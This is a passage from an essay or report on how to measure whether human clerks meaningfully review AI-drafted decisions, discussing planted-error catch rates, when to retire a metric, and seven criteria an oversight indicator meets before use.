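To check the metric, a fieldworker could go through ten caught and ten missed errors with the clerks after each round and ask what they had looked at. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly advises organisations to examine how often reviewers reject an AI's output, why, and how long they take, but to combine these figures with qualitative case reviews, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. South's double-counted loans are an example.

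Fieldworkers can also say when to retire the metric, for instance if clerks have learned to recognise the test cases. Another reason to retire a measure is that almost everyone scores at the top. Dong and colleagues kept only ten of their 24 measures of teaching quality for their main study, dropping those on which the AI had given top marks to almost every video in a pilot. Similarly, if nearly every office caught 98% of planted errors, the test would no longer separate good review from excellent review.

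This reply works well for one office over time, because the same researchers can track what has changed there. It is less convincing for comparisons between distant offices, where the same score may have different causes. The reply also depends on people reading the field notes, and a minister who wants to close South will quote the 10% and leave out the number of clerks.

### When an indicator is ready for use

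Researchers could reasonably ask an indicator to meet seven criteria before anyone bases a decision on it.

1. It responds when researchers deliberately change people's influence. If South gave its clerks more time and dropped the written explanations for a month, its catch rate should rise.
2. It stays roughly the same when only the AI's accuracy changes. The override rate fails this test.
3. A second team that plants its own errors gets a similar figure at the same office.
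4. Fieldworkers who have not seen the scores can predict which offices will do well.
5. An office cannot easily raise its score without reviewing drafts better. This requires publishing false alarms and the share of decisions that nobody reviews.
6. Better scores go with less harm to claimants, such as fewer wrongful refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the "occurrence and severity of harms", including harms that the human reviewers introduce.
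7. Its designers have written down what would make them change or retire it.

Researchers could check most of these at North and South within a year or two. The fourth needs more offices, because a fieldworker guessing at random would put two offices in the right order half the time. With six offices, the chance of guessing the whole order would be 1 in 720.
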